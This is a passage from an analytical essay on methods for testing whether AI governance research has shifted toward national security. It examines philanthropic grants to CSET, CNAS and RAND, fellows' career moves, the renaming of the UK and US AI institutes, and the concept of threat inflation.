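In the invented citation example, security publishing grew faster than other policy writing. Growth like that in the real field would need funding, and grant records can show who paid, when, and for what stated purpose. These records are most relevant to Jacobin's complaint about well-funded new institutions.

Open Philanthropy, the funder Jacobin had in mind, is a good case study because it lists its grants individually. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to TNW, a technology news site, it has directed about $7 billion since 2014, overwhelmingly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Much of that money passes through the couple's foundation, Good Ventures.

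### Building the series

A funding series needs one row per grant, with the recipient, award date, amount, term and stated purpose. Anyone can download Good Ventures' *Grants Database* as a spreadsheet, but the entries need cleaning. Good Ventures notes that the grants Open Philanthropy recommended also appear in Open Philanthropy's own database, so merging the two lists without removing duplicates would count many grants twice.

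Press announcements can cause the same error. CSET announced a $42 million donation that would sustain it through 2025. This is almost certainly the sum of two August 2021 grants, $38.92 million for general support and $3.33 million for biosecurity research. Filtering the database by topic will drop the biosecurity grant, while filtering by recipient will keep it.

Funders also revise old entries. Open Philanthropy once listed a three-year grant to CNAS at $4,816,710. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* now lists it at $5,149,398, with a note that the amount changed in April 2024. Researchers should save a dated copy of the records they use.

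This table lists the largest AI grants to three security-oriented centers: CSET, CNAS and RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the American military. All amounts come from the funder's pages.

| Recipient | Awarded | Amount | Stated term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55.0 million | 5 years |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8.0 million | None |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million | 3 years |
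| CNAS | July 2022 | $5.1 million | 3 years |
| RAND | 2023 | $5.5 million and $10.5 million | None |
| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million, $5 million and $6 million | None |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | None |
| CNAS | June 2025 | $8.3 million | 3 years |

These grants total $147 million. Secondary lists also show a $10 million gift to RAND in 2025. Such lists are useful for finding grants but not for confirming them, so the calculations below exclude this gift and then test how including it would change the results.

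### Award dates and grant terms

A researcher can count a grant in full in the year it was awarded or spread it over its term. Spreading CSET's first $55 million gives $11 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Counting by award year shows when the funder made its decision, while the spread figure is closer to what a center could spend on staff and reports each year.

The next table spreads each grant month by month over its term, starting from the award date, and counts grants without a stated term in full in the year of the award. The last column instead spreads CSET's $102 million evenly from 2019 to 2025, since CSET expected the money to last that long. The percentages assume that the funder also gave $20 million every year to other AI governance groups, a figure invented to turn amounts into shares.

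| Year | By award date | Over stated terms | With CSET's money lasting through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $55.0 million (73%) | $11.0 million (35%) | $14.6 million (42%) |
| 2020 | $0 (0%) | $11.0 million (35%) | $14.6 million (42%) |
| 2021 | $46.9 million (70%) | $24.4 million (55%) | $14.6 million (42%) |
| 2022 | $5.1 million (20%) | $24.8 million (55%) | $15.4 million (44%) |
| 2023 | $16.0 million (44%) | $41.7 million (68%) | $32.3 million (62%) |
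| 2024 | $13.5 million (40%) | $22.8 million (53%) | $29.8 million (60%) |
| 2025 | $10.8 million (35%) | $5.0 million (20%) | $19.5 million (49%) |

Measured by award date, the emphasis on security was strongest in 2019 and has roughly halved since. Measured over the stated terms, it rises until 2023 and then falls sharply. That fall is mostly an artifact, because CSET's stated terms end by mid-2024, although it still had money to spend. The last column is probably the most realistic, and shows a high and steady level from 2019 with an increase in 2023, when the gifts to RAND began. Adding the unconfirmed $10 million would raise the 2025 shares to 51, 43 and 60 percent respectively, and make that increase look permanent.

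The invented $20 million is about right for 2025. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* and Open Philanthropy list two grants to GovAI that year, totaling $5.8 million, and a $5.4 million grant to Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, which seems from its place in the list to date from the same year. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* reproduces an entry for a two-year, $11.5 million grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on standards, computing power and international governance. The four grants total $22.7 million, about twice the confirmed awards to CNAS and RAND.

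The invented figure is much too high for 2019. The funder's list for that year has only CSET and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and the funder guesses that less than 35 percent of the 80,000 Hours grant supported AI governance. CSET's share of the year's AI governance money would fall below 80 percent only if that grant exceeded $35 million. This is very unlikely, since Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the CSET grant as large compared with the funder's other grants to date. A complete study would look up the amount of every grant on the list, including smaller ones to security-oriented centers in 2020, which the table shows as zero.

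The choice of baseline matters even more than the choice between award dates and terms. 2025 shows a clear rise over 2015 to 2017, when the funder made no AI grant on this scale to a security-oriented center. But the security share of new awards was lower in 2025 than in 2018 and 2019 combined, because those years include the grant that founded CSET.

Some funding for security institutions predates CSET. Open Philanthropy's list includes grants to CNAS in 2017 and 2018 for the work of Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy. According to Open Philanthropy, Danzig planned to use one of the grants to keep sharing ideas about technological risk with American officials and to take those ideas to national security leaders abroad. Carnegie Corporation's *Center for a New American Security* also records a two-year grant to CNAS for a project on AI and international security, made in September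 2018, four months before the CSET grant.

Open Philanthropy also took its model of successful grantmaking from national security. The account it gives of its AI governance grants opens with a study of the Soviet nuclear arsenal that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations helped fund in 1991. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the study, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar on the findings, then helped draft the law under which the United States paid to dismantle thousands of Soviet warheads. Open Philanthropy cautioned that it was not comparing AI to loose nuclear weapons. Still, a grantmaker hoping to repeat that success has good reason to fund people defense officials will listen to.

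### Coding by recipient and by purpose

In all these figures, grants are coded by recipient, so any grant to CSET, CNAS or RAND counts as security money. Coding by stated purpose can give a very different result. The Good Ventures database lists ten AI grants from June 2025, totaling $16.3 million. The largest went to CNAS for a program called "AI Security and Stability", although Good Ventures describes the grant's purpose only as work on "artificial intelligence policy and governance". The next largest, $3.39 million, went to the University of California, Berkeley, to test AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

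| Coding rule | Grants that count as security | Share of the $16.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient is a security-oriented center | CNAS | 51% |
| The title refers to security or cyberattacks | CNAS, the Berkeley test and a cybersecurity bootcamp | 73% |
| As above, but using the description of the CNAS grant instead of its title | The Berkeley test and the bootcamp | 22% |

If cybersecurity had its own category, as it should in a codebook for publications, the last share would fall to zero. The grants are the same in every row, so the range from zero to 73 percent comes entirely from differences in the rules.

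Two people will usually agree on recipient codes, but the codes don't show what the money was for. Open Philanthropy gave CNAS $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on ways to prevent AI from causing accidental conflict between states. That is security research, but a critic of hostility toward China would presumably welcome it. Recipient codes also depend on a judgment about each organization's mission. IAPS does not describe itself as a security organization, but a coder who thought its work on computing power was about chip exports might classify it as one. That decision would raise the security share of the 2025 grants to CNAS, RAND, GovAI, Oxford and IAPS from 32 to 67 percent.

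The RAND gifts are the hardest to code by purpose, because the funder left that choice to the recipient. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes the first $5.5 million as spent at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who chose a technology policy training program and a research fund. Open Philanthropy reported that Matheny divided the next $10.5 million among the same training program, RAND's graduate school, a new center for the study of China and a research fund on emerging technology and security. It did not report how much each received, so we can't tell whether the gift mainly supported general education and research or the study of a rival state.

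Matheny was also CSET's founding director. At least $87 million of the $147 million went to institutions he led at the time, and Open Philanthropy warned in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if he left. The series may therefore partly measure the funder's confidence in one person. But CSET received $38.9 million in August 2021, when it had a new director, so that confidence was not the only reason for the grants.

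It is best to code each grant's recipient, topic and aim separately, and to leave the topic blank when it is not clear from the record. Any time series built from these codes would also have to account for growth in the funder's total giving. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that total giving rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, and that money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled. A researcher who used only the Good Ventures database would therefore miss a growing amount of this money.

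### Government and company money

RAND's government funding is much larger than any of these grants. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year. The Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies supplied $82.1 million, the Air Force $55.7 million and the Army $47.1 million. Together they supplied $184.9 million, which is 39 percent of RAND's revenue and more than Open Philanthropy's listed grants to all three centers over seven years. Adding the Department of Homeland Security's $58.3 million brings the share to 52 percent, though that department also handles disaster relief.

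A researcher can't add the $184.9 million to a series on AI governance, because RAND does not divide its revenue by subject. Much of the money presumably pays for work on personnel, logistics and weapons. The client list includes the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office but gives no amount for it. Federal contract records can fill part of this gap, since they describe individual projects. RAND's total alone is relevant to the critics' claim about dependence, because it shows how heavily the institution depends on security agencies. It does not show whether RAND's AI research depends on them.

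RAND does health research as well as security research. It received $72.6 million from the Department of Health and Human Services and related agencies, more than it received from the Air Force, so counting every RAND author as a security researcher would misclassify many people.

The defense industry's direct contribution appears to be small. Private companies supplied $2.9 million of RAND's revenue, or 0.6 percent. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists donors by size of gift and places the defense contractor Leidos in the $15,000 to $199,999 range, along with Scale AI, Microsoft and Google Research. Even a gift of $199,999 would equal about 0.2 percent of the $102 million from Open Philanthropy. Nvidia, which has a large commercial interest in the chip export rules that CSET studies, gave less than $15,000. These figures do not cover CNAS, and a company can also influence a center by hiring its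 staff or giving it data.

Private gifts are harder to trace than government contracts. CSET lists anonymous donors in two of its donor bands. RAND names donors who gave at least $100,000 but doesn't disclose how much each gave. Contributions and foundation money together made up $91.4 million of its revenue. Several of the named donors are charities that manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor recommends gifts but the charity appears as the giver. RAND identifies one gift from such a charity, the National Philanthropic Trust, as recommended by Coefficient Giving. It lists another from the same trust with no adviser, and others from Fidelity Charitable and Vanguard Charitable. Outsiders can't tell whether the people behind these other gifts wanted research on China, catastrophic risk or schools.

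Other foundations publish some grants, though the sums are small compared with Open Philanthropy's. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a one-year grant of $275,000 to CSET, starting in October 2024, for work on subjects ranging from military AI to the future of employment. Carnegie Corporation's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* lists a two-year grant, made in December 2025, to teach nuclear policy specialists about AI. That grant suggests that some growth comes from security experts entering AI governance because AI has become relevant to their old subject, which the critics' account overlooks.

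### Existential risk in security institutions

In October 2023 Politico made a nearly opposite accusation against the same funder. According to the summary in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a program called Horizon. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had one of these fellows, and other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The critics in Politico's report feared that this network would make Washington concentrate on long-term risks and neglect immediate rules to restrain technology companies.

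On this reading, worries about human extinction were moving into security institutions, rather than security thinking moving into AI governance research. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for funding CSET's creation support this reading. It wrote in 2019 that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, which "is not synonymous with security". It thought that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents, arms races and first strikes more likely, and hoped that better advice would make officials more cautious. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI as a security matter and provoke premature, harmful regulation.

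Founders Pledge, a smaller donor, gave similar reasons. Its *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* describes a $156,770 grant to help the American government detect and respond to threats from advanced AI. Founders Pledge was concerned about AI systems whose goals do not match human interests, and it gave the money to a defense think tank.

Open Philanthropy answers the charge that it buys support for its own concerns by saying that it does not require grantees to share them. In its account of its AI governance grants, it says it will fund work it considers useful "regardless of whether a given grantee has any interest in transformative AI". This is plausible for CSET, whose reports cover far more than catastrophe. But a funder can change a field without requiring agreement, by choosing which existing views to fund. Politico's report was mainly about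 that kind of selection.

Ben Buchanan, a CSET fellow who became a White House adviser, has also defended the network. He told the Washington Examiner that the law on temporary government appointments exists to bring in technical academics and that both Biden and Trump had used it. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, he also says that he followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff. That is a good reply to an accusation of misconduct, but it leaves open whether the funding affected which experts were available to hire.

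Republicans made a third complaint. In a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, cited the $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023 and accused RAND of an outsized role in President Biden's executive order on AI. Cruz thought the order's safety tests would lead to censorship. RAND's spokesperson had said it provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies. Most of its money came from elsewhere, although Moskovitz owned a stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, until he transferred it to charity in 2025.

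### Who influenced whom

Grant records can't settle these disputes because they show who received money but not what would have happened without it. The funder may have changed the recipient, or it may have chosen one that already did what it wanted. CNAS was a defense think tank before it received any AI grants. CSET's founding team included former officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and the intelligence community's research agency, so a grant can hardly have created their interest in security.

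Influence can also run from the recipient to the funder. Open Philanthropy funded the promotion of *Technology Roulette*, a report that Danzig had written for CNAS. It later cited the report to explain its doubts about technological superiority, using a defense expert's argument to justify a much larger grant to another security-oriented center. Someone who saw only the first grant might conclude that a philanthropist had brought its views to a defense think tank.

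A better test would compare what funded and unfunded groups published before and after the grants. Suppose security work rose from 20 to 45 percent of output at funded groups, and from 20 to 40 percent at similar unfunded ones. The grants would then account for at most about 5 of the 25 points, if both sets of groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. A researcher could check that assumption by comparing their trends in earlier years. Rejected applicants would make the best comparison, because they also wanted the money, but public databases list only successful applicants.

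This method works for groups like GovAI and CNAS, which existed before their grants, but not for CSET, which published nothing before 2019 because the largest grant in the series created it. For CSET, the researcher has to ask whether its staff would have done similar work elsewhere, and whether other scholars and officials changed course after reading its publications.

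## Tracking staff moves and changes in institutions

Career records show where CSET's researchers worked before 2019, which helps to answer whether they would have done similar work without the grant that founded the center. The records also provide a way to test the critics' claim that people who study AI governance increasingly come from national security or leave to work in it. The usual evidence for that claim is a handful of famous careers. A researcher has to follow everyone in a group, including lesser-known people, to learn whether those careers are typical.

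### Following a fixed group

The researcher first lists everyone who did AI governance research at a chosen set of organizations on a particular date, such as January 1, 2019. The researcher can then make a second list from a later date, follow each group for the same length of time, and compare them. CSET lists its staff online and labels former staff as alumni on pages such as *Jason Matheny*. But a current staff list omits people who have left and includes people who arrived after the start date, so the researcher needs archived copies. CSET's list also includes communications staff, whom a study of researchers should exclude, and non-resident fellows, whose main job may be elsewhere.

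The researcher then records each person's earlier and later jobs, with dates, and sorts the employers into security agencies, security-oriented centers, other government bodies, other research groups and companies. Some employers are hard to classify. Anthropic's head of global affairs, Tino Cuéllar, was previously president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation and American national security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. One coder might record his move as a departure from a security institution, and another as a move between two civilian employers. Coding the subject of each job separately from the employer would let readers see how much the classification of employers affects the results.

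The last step is to count moves in both directions. Suppose a researcher follows 100 people who have held an AI governance fellowship. The results below are invented.

| Job before the fellowship | Security job afterward | Other job afterward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Other | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The number of people working in security fell from 25 to 20 of the 100, because ten left security for good and only five joined from other kinds of work. It would be accurate to report that 20 of the 100 went into security jobs, but that figure includes 15 who came from other security jobs.

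Some fellowships recruit people who already have long security careers. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists Yvette Bourcicot, a former senior Army official who helped write the Defense Department's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons. If she returned to the Pentagon, counting her as an AI governance researcher drawn into security would be misleading. Summaries often omit the order in which people held their jobs. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* mentions alumni, affiliates and staff with experience at the National Security Council (NSC), the Senate and other government bodies, but not whether they gained it before or after joining GovAI.

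### Open Philanthropy and Horizon fellows

Open Philanthropy (2022) names all 15 people in that year's technology policy fellowship and their host organizations. The program trained fellows and matched them with full-time work on AI or biosecurity policy.

| Type of host | Fellows | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 1 | Office of the Under Secretary for Policy |
| Department of Homeland Security | 1 | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
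| Other federal agencies | 1 | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Congress | 2 | Senator Martin Heinrich's office and a Senate Commerce subcommittee |
| Think tanks and nonprofits | 10 | Two each at Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and the Center for Health Security; one each at CSET, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Democracy and Technology |

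Two of the 15 fellows went to the defense and homeland security departments. Adding the fellow at CSET makes three, or 20 percent. The Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Nuclear Threat Initiative also work on international security, and counting their fellows makes five, or 33 percent. If a coder counts pandemic preparedness as security, the two fellows at the Center for Health Security bring the total to seven, or 47 percent. Open Philanthropy's list does not separate AI fellows from biosecurity fellows, so a study of AI governance would first have to look up what each person worked on.

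The fellowship then became the main program of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit co-founded by Remco Zwetsloot, whom GovAI had listed under both GovAI and CSET. Politico's 2023 report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found Horizon fellows on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, in senators' offices and federal departments, and at RAND and CSET. Fellows' duties were not always obvious from where they worked. The Senate Commerce fellow, whom the committee later hired, worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes chip manufacturing and research. Senator Todd Young's fellow concentrated on the senator's role on a national security commission for biotechnology. Coding both jobs simply as "Congress" would hide the security element in the second.

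Horizon has grown quickly. Its 2025 cohort had 27 fellows, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. An early 2026 job advertisement, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*, stated that Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and expected to place another 35 that year. By July 2026 the program had more than 100 fellows and alumni and planned to make most offers for its 2027 cohort by the end of November, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

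Even if the security share of placements stayed at 20 percent, this growth would raise the number of new security fellows from three in 2022 to seven in 2026. The notice also reports that over 90 percent of alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles. It gives the State Department and the Department of War as examples, but the percentage covers every kind of policy job, so it cannot show a shift toward security. A researcher could get a breakdown by type of job from Horizon's published directory of fellows.

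Horizon's fellows decide which hosts to pursue, and the hosts decide whom to accept. A rise in security placements might therefore come from more fellows wanting security work, agencies recruiting more people, or a change in whom Horizon selected.

### The base-rate test

The share of alumni who take security jobs is hard to interpret without knowing what jobs were available. Suppose that 20 of 100 alumni take jobs in security agencies, and that a fifth of all comparable openings are there. If alumni took jobs at random, the expected number would also be 20, so there is no excess. If only a tenth of the openings were in security agencies, the expected number would be ten, and 20 would be a large excess.

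Chance can also make a group look unusual, especially a small one. With a base rate of 20 percent, random choice would usually put between 12 and 28 of 100 people in security posts. In a group of 15, the expected number is three, but five or more would occur about one time in six, and seven or more less than one time in 50. Whether Open Philanthropy's 2022 fellows look unusual could therefore depend on how the coder classifies four think-tank fellows. The coder also has to classify the openings by the same rules. Counting pandemic preparedness as security among the fellows but not among the available jobs would produce an excess of security posts even if the fellows had chosen at random.

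The hardest part is deciding which openings are comparable. They should be in the same city, of similar seniority, and open to people with the alumni's qualifications. Epoch AI has counted AI companies' job advertisements by type and region, and a researcher could do the same for Washington policy jobs. But governments fill some senior posts without advertising, and others require a security clearance. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that existing hiring and clearance procedures are too slow for the American government to bring in outside AI experts in a national security crisis.

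Clearance requirements can change whether alumni hold more security posts than the base rate predicts. Suppose 20 of 100 openings are in security agencies, but ten of those 20 are only for people who already have a clearance. Everyone else can choose from 90 openings, ten of them in security, so their base rate is 11 percent rather than 20. If 100 alumni without clearances held 20 security posts, that would be about nine more than expected.

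Another program's alumni can serve as a check on the estimate. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announces the placement of 15 technologists in congressional offices in 2026, to work on subjects including AI, data privacy and export controls. If Horizon's congressional fellows later took security jobs no more often than TechCongress fellows with similar earlier careers, there would be little reason to attribute their choices to Horizon. The comparison has to account for earlier careers because some of the TechCongress fellows came from defense technology.

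Comparing alumni's jobs with a correct base rate tests only one version of the critics' claim, that AI governance researchers are unusually drawn to security jobs. If security's share of openings and the share of alumni in security posts both rose from 10 to 20 percent, there would be no excess in either period, even though the share of alumni working in security had doubled. The unadjusted share is the better measure of whether more of them hold security jobs.

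Openings in security seem to be increasing. Horizon launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship in June 2026 to move experienced people into federal offices that deal with AI security. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Horizon's announcement of the fellowship, also describes a presidential memorandum from that month that ordered the government's personnel office to create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts for national security work. Counting the new fellows together with Horizon's regular ones could raise the security share of its alumni even if the regular fellows chose the same jobs as before, so a study should report the two programs separately.

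Some people will be impossible to trace. Intelligence officers may list only a parent department, or nothing, so public profiles probably understate moves into security. If 20 alumni are found in security jobs and 70 in other jobs, and ten cannot be traced, the security share is between 20 and 30 percent. Dropping the ten would give 22 percent, but that assumes untraced people are no more likely than others to work in security.

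### Careers between think tanks and the White House

Jason Matheny's career is the best-documented case of movement between CSET, RAND and the government. According to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), he worked at Oxford University and the World Bank, among other places, before directing the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for American intelligence agencies. He then founded CSET, led White House policy on technology and national security, and became president of RAND in July 2022.

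Other people from security-oriented centers entered the Biden administration at about the same time.

| Person | Before 2021 | In the Biden administration | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | IARPA, then CSET | White House coordinator for technology and national security | President of RAND |
| Tarun Chhabra | Pentagon, NSC, Brookings and CSET | NSC senior director for technology | Anthropic |
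| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown University and CSET | NSC director and White House adviser on AI | Professor at Johns Hopkins University |
| David Cohen | Treasury, then CNAS as an adjunct fellow | Deputy director of the CIA | Lecturer at Yale and adviser to Anthropic |

These careers are good evidence of close ties between the centers and the government, but weak evidence that AI governance researchers turned to security. Matheny's three moves after IARPA were all between security employers. Chhabra had written speeches for two defense secretaries and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tarun Chhabra*, served on the NSC from 2015 to 2017. Buchanan had a doctorate in war studies and had written books on cybersecurity and hacking before he joined the White House, according to AbeBooks' *Ben Buchanan*. He returned to a university afterward, which a count of only moves into government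 would miss.

The ties can still affect policy. Matheny served on the National Security Commission on AI, which recommended changes to national policy in March 2021. When he was appointed to his White House job, FedScoop reported that it put him in a position to help oversee those changes. He held three titles there at once, including one at the NSC and one at the White House science office, so a coder who counted titles instead of people would record three moves. Jeff Alstott, who worked alongside him in the White House, also went to RAND. In April 2023 Alstott wrote that he had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff members, and stressed that it was not a RAND report. A study of publications would miss this influence.

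The base-rate test is harder to interpret when colleagues follow one another, because it treats each person's choice as independent. If one appointment leads to three more, the four moves are weaker evidence of a general pattern than four unrelated decisions would be. A researcher can allow for this by grouping people who worked together and checking whether the result depends on any one group.

Changes of administration also affect when staff move. Korman (2021), writing for CNAS, announced that several of its adjunct fellows were entering government in January 2021, when Biden took office. A group followed from 2020 to 2022 would contain many moves into government, and a group followed from 2024 to 2026 would contain many departures. The difference between the two groups would reflect changes of administration as much as changes in the field. Following each group for at least four years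 would reduce this problem.

Public records are also biased toward prominent people. Journalists and official websites record the careers of people like Matheny, while a junior analyst who leaves CSET for law school may disappear from public view. If prominent people go into government more often than their colleagues do, a sample weighted toward them will exaggerate the share who move. The list therefore has to be complete at the start date.

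### National security hires at AI companies

Chhabra testified to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 as Anthropic's head of national security. In his written statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. He recommended strict export controls and cited a CSET paper by Zwetsloot and colleagues to support a point about Chinese technical education. His job clearly involves AI governance, but most coders would classify his employer as commercial. A study that coded only employers would record his last move as a departure from security.

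Anthropic has recruited other former officials. Joel Meyer, a member of CSET's advisory board, served at the Department of Homeland Security and on the NSC before leading Anthropic's business with civilian federal agencies. In August 2025, the company formed an advisory council on national security and government work. CDO Magazine (2025) names two former senators and a former acting defense secretary among its members. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* also lists Cohen and Richard Fontaine, who runs CNAS. Fontaine did not change jobs, so his seat should count as a tie between Anthropic and CNAS rather than a career move.

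OpenAI has hired more than a dozen people with national security experience, according to Jacobin (2025), which regards the hires as part of an effort to sell to the military. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, keeps a broader count of senior Biden officials who joined AI companies. Its tracker began with 98 people and soon passed 100, including 22 at OpenAI. The two OpenAI counts probably overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

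Neither count is a rate. The Revolving Door Project includes only people who joined the AI industry, so its list can't show what proportion of senior Biden officials did so, or whether security officials were more likely to than others. It covers officials from across the government, not just from security agencies. The project also notes that the Trump administration may have forced out some of the career officials. Some security agencies have had large cuts, and Horizon reports that CISA lost about a third of its staff in a year. A rise in moves from such agencies to AI companies might therefore reflect layoffs more than the companies' demand for security experts.

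Many of these jobs also don't involve research. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic were each advertising ten sales roles that covered the federal government. Katrina Mulligan leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, and The Information reported that she helped explain the company's Pentagon contract to worried employees. A study of AI governance research should count Chhabra, who publicly argues for particular policies, but probably not a salesperson who used to work at the Pentagon. Both would belong in a study of whether AI companies as a whole have moved closer to security agencies.

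Officials from outside the traditional security agencies also move to these companies. *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (Financial News, 2026) reported that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former senior official at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, to its board in September 2026. Whether his earlier post counts as a security job depends on how the coder classifies the institute, whose name and remit have changed.

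### The renamed British and American institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Judging by the names, Britain turned toward security and the United States toward commerce. To find out whether more than the names changed, a researcher would compare each institute's mandate, publications and staff before and after the name change.

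Britain's institute announced a narrower remit along with its new name. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, described the new focus as harms with a clear perpetrator, namely biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech were explicitly out of scope. The center objected that accidents can be just as serious, since AI systems in electricity grids or financial markets might malfunction without anyone attacking them.

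The institute's work did not change as much as this objection implies. Under its old name, it had already tested whether AI models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. In July 2025, five months after the name change, it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. This research addresses accidents and loss of control rather than misuse. Fraud and child abuse are usually handled by the police, not national security agencies. The exclusion of bias is the clearest change, and it gives more support to critics who say that security is displacing work on present harms than to those who object to hostility toward China.

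National security is central to CAISI's remit, although its name contains neither "safety" nor "security". According to Horizon, it has a mandate to lead evaluations of AI capabilities that matter for national security, including capabilities related to cyberattacks and biology. It has also evaluated foreign models, such as V4 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some of this work began before the American institute took its current name in June 2025. In November 2024 it set up a task force with the defense, energy and homeland security departments to test AI models for national security risks, so dating its turn to security from the renaming would place it at least seven months too late.

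Comparing the institutes' published work would show how much of each one's effort went to these subjects. For a hypothetical institute, the comparison might cover 40 reports from the year before it changed its name and 60 from the year after.

| Main subject | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons | 20 (50%) | 33 (55%) |
| Accidents and loss of control | 14 (35%) | 27 (45%) |
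| Bias and other social harms | 6 (15%) | 0 (0%) |

The institute would have ended its work on social harms but replaced it mostly with work on accidents rather than misuse, so its security share would have risen by only five points. The researcher would also have to consider what the institute did not publish, because security agencies often classify the results of tests on weapons and cyberattacks. A shift toward classified work could make the published output look less concerned with security than before.

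Archived staff pages and professional profiles could show whether a shift came from new staff (composition) or from the original researchers changing subjects (conversion). Budget cuts should be analyzed separately, since an institute that laid off most of its social scientists might have a higher share of security staff without hiring any.

In the United States, the larger change may be in which agency tests models. CAISI has voluntary agreements with the leading AI developers, but the June 2026 executive order lets the NSA decide which models to cover. The order gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role in designing the new cyber capability tests and the framework for early access. The companion national security memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. In June, Horizon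 considered CAISI's future an open question and noted reports that some evaluation work might be moving to the NSA, whose AI Security Center already works with CAISI.

Such a transfer would fit Leicht's definition of securitisation, since control would pass from a civilian agency to an intelligence agency. It could also make CAISI look less focused on security, because its remaining work would be on standards and commercial uses. A study that followed only CAISI would then show a decline in security work just as the government's testing of AI became more closely tied to national security. The researcher can avoid this mistake by recording which agency tests models each year.

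## Telling a security framing from a real threat assessment

If the testing of AI models passes to the NSA, the reason may be that officials have come to see AI as a security matter, or that the models have become good enough at hacking for the government to need the NSA's expertise. In either case, we would expect more security research, more money for security-oriented centers and more security jobs. The measures described so far can therefore show that a shift took place, but not whether the danger justified it.

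Securitization theory does not settle whether a threat is real, partly because Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde doubted that anyone had an objective measure of security. A false alarm that persuades a parliament also has much the same political effects as a true one. But critics of AI governance research usually mean that it exaggerates the threat from China or the risk of catastrophe, and the theory offers no way to check whether they are right.

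### Threat inflation

Other scholars study exaggeration directly. In *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), A. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. The standard case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In a 2004 article on how the Bush administration sold that war, Chaim Kaufmann listed several signs of inflation. Officials may make claims that disinterested experts would find implausible, assume the worst on many unrelated questions, hold reassuring evidence to a stricter standard than alarming evidence, or use circular reasoning.

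Assuming the worst on unrelated questions is the easiest of these signs to look for in writing about AI. Suppose a paper takes the more alarming view of how fast AI will improve, how close China is to matching American chips, how easily spies could steal a model and how willing Beijing would be to use it. If the questions were unrelated and the evidence on each were evenly balanced, a neutral author would take the alarming view on all four only one time in 16. But the questions are partly related, since faster progress makes theft more worthwhile, so a neutral author would do this more often and the pattern is less suspicious.

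Systematic biases toward competitive strategies could lead a researcher to exaggerate a threat sincerely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a chapter in Thrall and Cramer's book in which Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon document such biases.

Scholars could check the claims about Iraq's weapons against the facts, because inspectors looked for stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion and found none. Most claims about AI are harder to assess because they concern events that have not happened, so a study has to compare them with the best estimates available when the claims were made.

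### How much one danger grew in 2026

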